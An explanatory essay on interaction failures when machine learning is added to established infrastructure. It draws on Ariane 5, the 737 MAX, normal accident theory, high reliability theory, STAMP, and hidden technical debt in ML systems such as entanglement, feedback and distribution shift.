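# How adding machine learning to established infrastructure can cause failures that no single part explains

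## What does it mean for a failure to come from a combination of parts?

Safety researchers have long argued that a system can fail because of how its parts affect one another, even if every part does what its designers asked of it. One of the best-known examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which involved no machine learning. Some of these researchers expect machine learning to create new ways for such failures to happen. Many operators are now adding it to critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose disruption would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Engineers have run most of these systems for decades and know the equipment well. Operators use machine learning to forecast demand, spot faults or, in some cases, adjust equipment directly.

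### The first flight of Ariane 5

An Ariane 5 rocket lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and flew normally for about half a minute before it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the figures to the main computer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over from the other. Their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

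One routine in the unit's software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if a countdown was halted late, the launch team could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. During those 40 seconds the routine computed a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one with a maximum value of 32,767. The number could not reach that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

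At 36.7 seconds after engine ignition, the number grew too large for the standby unit, which shut down. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. The standby unit offered no protection because it ran the same software on the same flight. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail at once for one shared reason.

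The engineers had examined this kind of conversion and identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80%, and reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three from overflowing. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier followed that specification, including its instruction to stop the processor whenever the software detected an exception.

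The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody tested it with the flight path of Ariane 5. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because the units had already passed their own qualification. The Board judged that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault. In *Ariane 501* (1996), a summary of the inquiry, the European Space Agency blamed "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software" and promised that developers would tell the system's designers how each item behaves, and that the designers would tell developers how they meant to use it in flight.

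### Failed parts and failed combinations

A component failure occurs when a part does not do what its specification requires, such as when a pump seizes or a sensor gives wrong readings. An interaction failure comes from how parts affect one another, and it can occur even when each part meets its specification.

Ariane 5 does not fit neatly into either category. The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software", which suggests a defective part. But the unit shut down as its specification required, and the Board described both units as still healthy at that moment. Gérard Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) treats the accident as a case study in system engineering. An analyst can nearly always claim that no part failed by pointing to something the specification left out, so the label alone explains little. The distinction does affect the remedy,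 because a better-made unit built to the same specification would also have shut down.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes a clearer case, that of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software switched off the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified. John Thomas (2024) explains in *STPA Introduction*, which covers a method of hazard analysis, that the problem was easy to overlook because neither the hardware's behaviour nor the software's matched any failure that engineers had defined for it.

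In 2019, a disruption hit rail services around London's Victoria and London Bridge stations after backup systems did not engage. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, a study for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, found that no component had failed by its own local rules. They consider it a key factor that the power supply had not critically failed either, so the signals reaching the separate systems were too weak to trigger corrective action.

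These cases depend on the difference between reliability and safety. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes were still reliable, because they weren't designed to stop the car in that distance. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. Conversely, a machine that often breaks down, but always into a harmless state, is unreliable but safe.

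The two goals can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse. Reliability still matters, since many accidents do start with a broken part, but testing each part separately doesn't show how the parts will behave together.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on safety often call interaction failures emergent. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) distinguishes two senses of the word. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. It is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. His example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Shapes called gliders form on the grid. They surprise people who know only the rules,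 but anyone can derive them by calculation. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

The Ariane 5 failure was weakly emergent at most. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software in a simulation with the rocket's actual trajectory and reproduced the chain of events. The information needed to predict the explosion had existed before launch, but nobody had combined it.

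Engineers use the terms more loosely. In *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems*, Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan (2020) define an emergent failure as a disproportionately large disruption in which the larger system fails although the individual systems within it do not. They call the emergence "strong" when nobody had imagined the path to the failure. But they selected only cases that science can explain, all of which are weak by Chalmers's definition. Carhart and colleagues point out that whether something is "unexpected" depends on the observer, since one engineer may foresee what surprises another. They also record the objection that a scientific phenomenon should not depend on what somebody knows.

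That objection may matter for metaphysics, but what people could foresee is relevant to safety, because an accident happens when the people responsible did not see it coming with the tools and time they had. The claim about machine learning in infrastructure therefore needs only the weak sense, "not foreseen in practice". Showing that investigators explained an accident afterwards does not refute this claim. The claim also gives no grounds for saying that such failures are unpredictable by nature, and better tests might find some of them in advance.

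### Where machine learning sits in a plant

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. NIST, the US standards institute, lists industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples, and says operational technology is found in all critical infrastructure.

Its basic unit is the controller, a device, program or person that measures a process and acts on it to keep it where it should be. For example, a controller that tops up a water tank reads the level, opens a valve, then reads the level again and adjusts the valve. This repeating cycle is called a feedback loop. A controller also needs a representation of the process to determine its next action, which safety engineers call its process model. A human operator's process model is mental. The process model in Ariane 5's main computer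 consisted of figures from the guidance unit, and when those figures became wrong, the computer gave steering commands that were correct for the flight the figures described but wrong for the rocket's actual flight.

A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fit to data with machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. It may be a controller, or it may supply some of the information a controller uses, as a forecast does.

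Plant engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort operational technology and the office networks above it into layers. In guidance for infrastructure operators, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, matched these layers with established and potential uses of AI. The table gives one use per layer.

| Layer | What it contains | Example of a use |
|---|---|---|
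| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators that touch the physical process | Sensor readings become training data for predictive models |
| 1: local control | Programmable controllers that regulate one process or production line | A small pre-trained model inside the controller detects local anomalies |
| 2: supervision | Control-room systems that oversee one process | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
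| 3: site operations | Systems that oversee a whole site and store its history | A model estimates from past data when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business systems | Company networks outside the control system | A language model or software agent helps to streamline business processes |

Predictive models are typically used in layers 0 to 3, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the business layers, where they may use data exported from the plant. An error in the business layers usually has to pass through people or other systems before it reaches a valve, while an error in layer 1 may reach it directly.

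The risk depends on the layer and also on whether the component advises an operator or acts by itself. A maintenance model with read-only access to plant data produces a recommendation, and somebody decides whether to follow it. Direct control removes that step. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control equipment, and the chemical company ENEOS Materials announced that an ENEOS Materials plant would formally adopt a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the best results. By then, the controller had run a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, for almost a year.

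According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the companies trained the program on a simulator built from plant data rather than on the live plant, and engineers then checked its control actions and their safety before the move towards autonomous operation. The year of operation is evidence that a learned component can keep a demanding process steady, though it comes from the companies themselves and covers only one column.

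Many uses of machine learning fall between advice and control. A demand forecast that seems advisory is part of a control loop if another program automatically schedules generators from it. The effect is much the same when an operator accepts every recommendation without checking.

### The claim, and what counting can show

Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Organising AI for safety* (*Safety Science*), hold that combining AI with established technologies makes "seemingly well-understood systems" so much more complex that unexpected new vulnerabilities may arise alongside the expected benefits. They present this as the major underlying assumption of their analysis of small power grids, not as a finding. CISA and ASD's ACSC go further and write that integrating AI into an existing control network "inevitably generates new failure states".

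Both statements are hard to deny if taken literally, because any new part can break in some way that the old system could not, and "may arise" means only that such failures are possible. The claim becomes interesting only if it includes three further points: that the new failures come from interactions and not just from a bad model, that ordinary testing tends to miss them, and that they are frequent or severe enough to weigh against the learned component's benefits. Each of these could be false while the others hold.

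A common shortcut is to count the pairs of parts that could interact. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each part could affect *n* − 1 others and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice. Ten parts give 45 pairs and twenty give 190, so doubling the parts more than quadruples the pairs. An engineer with time to study all 45 pairs may not have time to study all 190.

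But this counts possible interactions, most of which may not exist. Air traffic control has many parts, yet Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that its designers deliberately divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact, limited the handovers between them and kept ample distance between aircraft, so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. A large system built this way can have fewer dangerous interactions than a small one in which every part interacts with every other.

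The count can also be too low, because it leaves out effects that need three parts at once and loops in which an effect returns to its source. Twenty parts allow 1,140 combinations of three. Slides from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, list among the assumptions of traditional safety analysis that engineers can examine interactions in pairs and that the parts have no feedback loops. Carhart and colleagues trace the underlying condition to the systems theorist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who held that studying parts separately works when their interactions are weak enough to neglect and their effects add up. Whether a learned component breaks that condition depends on what it connects to and how strongly, neither of which can be determined from the number of parts.

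## Why would parts that work correctly produce an accident?

Researchers have looked for properties that make a system dangerous, since the number of parts alone does not determine this. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how parts interact and how quickly trouble spreads between them. Todd La Porte, Karl Weick and others asked how some organisations run hazardous technology for years with few serious accidents. Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. These ideas predate the use of machine learning in infrastructure, but recent writers on AI have borrowed from all of them.

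### Normal accidents

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, he attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced indications that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

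The theory assumes that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Designers therefore add safeguards such as alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident. It is "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, even if the accident is very rare. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow considers them preventable.

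Whether a system is prone to system accidents depends on two properties. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect or cannot readily see. It tends to be high where parts sit close together, where one part serves several functions, where there are many feedback loops, and where instruments show the state of the process only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is complex in this way. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system "linear". On an assembly line, for example, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

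Tight coupling is the condition in which one event quickly forces the next, with little slack or time to intervene. The steps have to happen in a fixed order, nobody can delay them, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers put there. Perrow's chart combines the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
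| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research and development firms |

Perrow expects system accidents where complex interactions and tight coupling occur together. A dam is tightly coupled, so one broken component can bring down others and cause a disaster, but the cause is usually easy to understand. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled enough to replace an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision. Most systems develop simpler interactions over time because designers avoid complexity when they can. The jet engine, for example, is simpler in this sense than the piston engine. A new component could have the opposite effect. If machine learning made the interactions in a power grid harder to see, the grid would become more like a nuclear plant, which is both complex and tightly coupled.

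The combination also makes it hard to settle who should make decisions. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole, so Perrow argued that decisions have to be centralised. But when several small failures combine in an unfamiliar way, the operators closest to the equipment are best placed to work out what is happening, so decisions also need to be decentralised. Perrow thought it was difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to do both. The only clear solution he saw was massive redesign, which would make the system less efficient. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended redesigning the system, scaling it back or abandoning it.

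### Organisations that have few accidents

High reliability theory began with organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought nearly impossible. La Porte and Paula Consolini drew on studies of two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams.

The carriers were especially puzzling. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe a surprisingly flexible organisation. They had expected a ship that ran by the book, since the Navy has a steep hierarchy and strong means of enforcing it. Electrical utilities and air traffic control rely on long training, careful selection and stable teams. The paper notes that the Navy, by contrast, does well with a young and largely inexperienced crew, even though it replaces half of its managing officers each year and has to rebuild its working environment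 about every eighteen months.

Part of the explanation is that authority can shift. The Navy's chain of command governs the ship, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes this as the theory's answer to Perrow's dilemma: these organisations centralise their goals and culture but decentralise their decisions. People who share priorities and have practised the same emergencies need less supervision when one of them has to act alone.

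Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned the observations into advice for managers. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, from Finland's transport agency Traficom, summarises their list as attention to failures, simplifications, operations, resilience and distributed expertise. Weick (2007), in the opening chapter of a book with Sutcliffe, describes organisations that did the reverse, where small failures went unnoticed, people accepted simple diagnoses, and experts deferred to authorities. The University of Michigan Business School's *Managing the Unexpected* recommends encouraging staff to report errors, because a lapse in one place may point to weakness in another.

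The theory relies on skilled people because written procedures cover only the situations somebody foresaw. Weick, in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, argues that as technology grows more complex, an organisation has to increase its "human complexity" to match, through better communication and sensible delegation. A crew with varied experience and permission to depart from routine can respond to more situations than any manual lists. This freedom has limits, though. Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor on deck can abort a landing but not order one, and that the conditions for aborting are fairly simple.

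### Accidents as inadequate control

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which no component failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil, and the computer did as specified. By coincidence, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

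More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. The plant lacked a rule that water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to enter, which the software could have enforced by always opening the water valve before the catalyst valve. Leveson calls such a rule a safety constraint. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when the system does not adequately enforce its safety constraints, whether the trouble starts with a broken part, an outside disturbance or an interaction between working parts.

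Leveson adopts four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of it. The model may contain one or two variables, as in a thermostat, or be very large, as in air traffic control. Either kind can be wrong, as the model in Ariane 5's main computer was. At Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and received feedback that it had moved when it had not, because the indicator showed only that power had reached the valve. A person who supervises an automatic controller also needs a model of what the automation will do.

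Managers, companies and regulators are also controllers in this theory, because they set constraints on the level below and need feedback about whether those constraints hold. Dulac and colleagues apply this to the contamination of drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, where about 2,400 people became ill and seven died. The pumps and pipes alone would not explain the accident, because the government had also closed its own water-testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the relevant ministries, so the officials responsible for oversight no longer received the information they needed.

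### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX let us compare the theories on a single case. The 737 dates from the 1960s. For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used fixed rules, not machine learning, but it was a new automatic controller in an old design. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

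Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that a repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, and the false reading set it off. Whenever the captain trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could act again five seconds later. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual.

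Perrow's theory explains the confusion in the cockpit well. The sensor served several functions, so the same false reading also triggered a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides disagree. The pilots could not see that these warnings had a single source. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator without these other alarms. The coupling was also tight, because the aircraft was low and MCAS kept moving the stabiliser.

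Yet the crashes probably don't qualify as system accidents in Perrow's strict sense. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. The US House transport committee's 2020 report on the MAX describes such mistakes. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The theory explains why the crew could not understand the aircraft, but it is less useful for explaining why Boeing did not act on such a warning.

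The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same trouble on the same aircraft. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser, adjusted it by hand and reached Jakarta. Their log entry mentioned neither the stall warning nor cutting the power, and Indonesian investigators listed these omissions among the contributing factors. According to high reliability theory, an organisation preoccupied with failure would have learned more from that flight. But a skilled response was not enough on the Ethiopian flight. Boeing had told airlines how to respond after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then they could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the forces on it. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The American and French investigation agencies objected that the Ethiopian investigators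 had paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft, including its speed.

In STAMP's terms, MCAS had a wrong value in its process model, and its response would have been correct if the aircraft's nose had been too high. The Lion Air pilots had no model of MCAS. Boeing's safety assessment was based on an inaccurate model of pilots, in which they would quickly recognise the problem and counter it. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In 2019, an international panel convened by the US aviation regulator found that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

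STAMP gives the broadest explanation here because it includes the sensor, the pilots, the company and the regulator. It does not show how much each contributed. It may also make the lesson seem newer than it was, since a sensor did fail, and ordinary reliability engineering already warns against letting a single sensor command a flight control. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column.

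### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are so ill-defined that nobody can be sure what it covers. He also argues that the theory appears to be wrong in some crucial respects and has very limited relevance to policy.

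Air traffic control shows why the definitions matter. Perrow lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems at the start of his article, but later says that separation rules and narrow routes have loosened the coupling somewhat. High reliability researchers cited air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system with few accidents, which would count against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues classify it as loosely coupled, so the same safety record supports him. Unless researchers agree on a measure beforehand, they can choose the classification that suits their theory after seeing the record.

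Some researchers have tried to measure complexity and coupling. Perrow cites work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that scored both in the petroleum industry and, by his account, supports the theory. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) responds to the complaint about imprecise definitions. Sammarco, who was working on mining safety, looked for metrics that engineers could apply to a computer system's requirements, when changes are still cheap. These efforts suggest that the terms can be defined more precisely, at least within one industry, but they don't provide a scale for comparing a power grid with an aircraft.

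Perrow largely accepts the criticism that the theory covers few accidents, since he says himself that system accidents are rare. He studies them because some systems could cause a catastrophe. That is a fair reason to take system accidents seriously, but it doesn't give an operator reason to assume that the next failure will be a system accident.

Leveson objects that both older schools confuse reliability with safety. High reliability researchers praise operators as reliable when they break a rule to prevent an accident. By the engineering definition, those operators are unreliable, even though they acted safely. The Three Mile Island operators were reliable by that definition because they followed their training, but their actions were unsafe. Dulac and colleagues find the same confusion in Perrow, who "seems to assume that accidents require failures of components". If so, his theory would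 not cover the English reactor.

Both schools have a partial answer. Perrow counts faulty designs and procedures as failures, as well as faulty equipment, so he could say that the reactor's design failed. This preserves his theory by making "failure" very broad. Karlene Roberts, one of the carrier researchers, defined a high reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Her definition is closer to what Leveson calls safety than to what Leveson calls reliability. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test, because one can imagine a catastrophe at every second of the day. They would compare accident rates instead, and the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

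They also question whether the carrier studies apply to the systems Perrow described. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas Perrow's complex systems are by definition ones that nobody understands so fully. The researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert aircraft in bad weather. If the carriers were well understood and had slack, their good safety records are weak evidence about systems that lack both. This criticism matters for machine learning because incomplete understanding is often the problem there.

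Dulac and colleagues are less convincing when they write that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) proposes breaking systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this makes them less efficient. His disagreement with Leveson is mainly about whether companies will pay for simpler designs. Leveson expects that engineers can achieve most goals with such designs, but Perrow doubts that the people in charge will choose them.

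### Do the theories predict anything?

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in some systems is weaker than it sounds. Suppose each plant of some type has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰, or about 0.4%, for one plant and 1 − 0.9999¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 80%, for 400 independent plants. A regulator of all 400 should therefore expect an accident, even though the operator of any one plant should not. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a similar point from a paper by Shrivastava and colleagues, that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait is longer than the system's life.

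A more useful prediction would be that plants that are more complex and more tightly coupled have more system accidents than otherwise similar plants. Investigators seldom collect the evidence needed to test this. Perrow observes that they find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident.

The turn of the millennium was close to a test of the theory. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that they would fail together and cause disasters. Perrow reports many failures, including in cash machines, power plants and traffic lights, but says they stayed isolated. He attributes this to extensive repairs beforehand. He also concludes that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that the theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than the loose networks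 that connect them. He deserves credit for narrowing the theory, although he did so after seeing the result.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two older theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who was not a neutral judge, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. In their account, daily practice drifts from written procedure, the organisation becomes more loosely coupled than its designers intended, and a sudden emergency then demands close coordination that it can no longer provide. This is plausible, and one could look for such drift before an accident. But it also lets high reliability theorists explain away any accident by saying that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable by the time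 it happened.

STAMP is difficult to refute for a different reason. If safety means adequate control, every accident shows inadequate control, and none could count against the theory. Leveson offers STAMP mainly as a way to find more causes, and her example is the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, but "R" stood for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for this one step, from the captain's haste to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. All are plausible, and an investigator who settles on one will overlook the repairs suggested by the other six. The fair test of STAMP is therefore whether engineers who use it find hazards that other methods miss, before those hazards cause an accident. STPA, the hazard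 analysis method built on STAMP, is meant to do this.

### From the theories to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy write that giving AI components a broader and more complex role makes a system less comprehensible, "leading to an increase in normal accidents". This follows from Perrow's theory only if two further conditions hold. The component has to make the whole system harder to understand, not just be hard to understand itself. The system also has to be tightly coupled, because otherwise operators will have time to sort out the confusion. A learned model that replaces a tangle of hand-written rules, or that only flags pumps for inspection, may meet neither condition.

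In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built controllers that estimated unknown properties of a plant while running it. These adaptive controllers brought a new kind of failure, known as bursting, in which they could work for a long time and then suddenly begin to oscillate. During a calm period, the measurements varied too little to reveal the plant's properties, so the controller's estimates drifted until the plant oscillated. The oscillation supplied enough information to correct the estimates, and the plant settled down again. A simple thermostat cannot fail this way because it estimates nothing. Adaptation can therefore add a hazard, though a controller whose model stays fixed after training would not drift in this way.

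Gazos and colleagues infer from high reliability theory that replacing operators with narrow AI, which is trained on data for a specific task, may remove a source of safety. Their reason is that people can improvise and take novel actions. The argument needs evidence that the system's operators have rescued it by improvising, and that nobody will be able to do so after the change. The theory gives no reason to expect a loss of safety where equipment acts too fast for any person to intervene. Gazos and colleagues also think AI might loosen coupling in some systems, which would reduce the danger by Perrow's reasoning.

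STAMP transfers to AI with the fewest assumptions because it applies to any controller. Gazos and colleagues note that an AI controller's process model comes from the AI method, and that its training data limits its output. If the plant enters a state unlike those in the training data, the controller may act on an incorrect process model, as MCAS did. The error can cause an accident only if it reaches the equipment and no constraint elsewhere stops it, and engineers can check both conditions on a particular plant.

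Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw on a different body of theory, the study of complex systems such as insect colonies and financial markets. They argue that AI systems have similar feedback loops and cascades, and imagine a faulty AI system at a wastewater plant releasing untreated effluent that harms people and marine life. Their definition of complexity, from Herbert Simon, requires only that inferring the behaviour of the whole from its parts is "not a trivial matter". That difficulty alone does not make a disaster likely. The risk also depends on how connected the system is, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems in closed settings, or with few connections to other systems, probably pose less severe risks.

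## What does a learned component change in an established system?

Engineers keep large systems manageable by dividing them into modules, parts they can replace without redesigning everything around them. When a pump at a waterworks wears out, the company looks up the required flow and pressure and buys any pump that provides them. This works as long as the specification covers everything the rest of the system relies on, and the specification for Ariane 5's guidance unit did not. Machine learning makes this harder because nobody can write a complete specification for a learned component.

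*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015), the standard account of the consequences, observes that people need machine learning exactly when they cannot write the behaviour they want as program logic. If a grid operator could write down how demand depends on the weather, the calendar and the habits of a million households, it would not need to fit a model. Instead, it has past examples and a score, such as an average error of 3% on last year's data. Two forecasts with the same score can be wrong at different hours, and the score does not show which errors the rest of the grid can tolerate.

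The paper describes lessons from running live systems, so it is good evidence that the problems exist. It is only weak evidence of how common they are, because it does not count how often each one occurs.

### Hidden dependence between inputs, models and users

Learned components, or their inputs, are entangled when changing one alters how the others behave. This happens because training sets the weight of each input in light of all the others. Suppose a water company forecasts demand from the temperature, the rainfall and a flow meter that reads 5% low. Training compensates for the faulty meter, so the forecast is accurate. When a technician recalibrates the meter, the forecast becomes too high. Retraining would fix that, but it could also change how strongly the forecast responds to temperature and rainfall, even though nobody changed those inputs.

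Sculley and colleagues call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs. Many changes in fact make no noticeable difference, but engineers often can't tell in advance which ones will. *Piccolo* (2026), a paper on AI decision models, reports that rearranging the layout of a model's input, without changing the model's weights, raised its score on one test by 1.14 points and lowered it on another by 3.00.

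Engineers can also create entanglement by using one model to correct another. A grid operator with a good forecast for ordinary days might train a second model to correct it on public holidays, then a third to correct the second during school holidays. Each added model depends on the particular errors of the model it corrects. Sculley and colleagues warn of an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one of the models more accurate makes the whole system worse.

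People may also depend on a model without its owners knowing. Suppose a grid operator saves its demand forecast to a shared database. Maintenance planners use it to choose quiet hours for taking power lines out of service, and another team feeds it into a model of electricity prices. Later, the forecasting team raises the forecast at busy times as a precaution. The planners now find fewer quiet hours and postpone repairs, and nobody on the forecasting team knows why. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. They recommend restricting access to a model's output, since engineers with a deadline will use whatever signal is available.

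### Feedback, shift and unfamiliar input

A model that influences decisions can shape its own future training data. If a water company uses a model to rank its pipes by risk of leaking and sends inspectors to those at the top, the inspectors will find leaks only where they look. The next year's data will then contain many leaks from pipes that the model already ranked highly and few from the others. An early mistake can survive every retraining, and tests on the same data will not reveal it. The company could reduce the problem by also inspecting some pipes chosen at random. Sculley and colleagues consider feedback harder to detect when two separate systems affect each other through the outside world. For example, the trades of one investment company's model can change the prices that another company's model uses.

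This feedback can be more extreme in language models. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes "model collapse", in which models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose information about the original data. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that a model's accuracy withstood some errors in the training data it had generated, but crashed once the errors passed a certain level. A leak model is less exposed to this danger because inspectors dig up real pipes, and their findings can correct it.

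Distribution shift is a difference between a learned component's training data and the data it meets in use. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) describes a gradual shift in California, where customers have installed more than 17 gigawatts of solar panels on their own premises. The grid operator sees this power only indirectly, as lower demand at midday and a steep rise in the evening. This pattern changes from year to year as people add panels, so a forecasting model trained on old data has learned a pattern that is out of date.

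Shift can also be sudden, as in a heat wave. Hong and Lee cite an outside analysis of the July 2024 heat wave in California, which found that the operator's day-ahead forecast had an average error of 4.55% and missed peak load by 3,211 megawatts. Commercial forecasts for the event had an average error of 2.65%, so good forecasts were still possible despite the unusual weather. In Hong and Lee's own experiments, the average error was 3.4% higher than usual when the temperature exceeded 30°C.

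A learned component usually produces an answer even when its input is unlike anything in its training data. If the temperature is five degrees above any previous record, a load-forecasting model still returns a figure in megawatts that looks like any other. Some models also estimate their own uncertainty, but they base that estimate on past data too.

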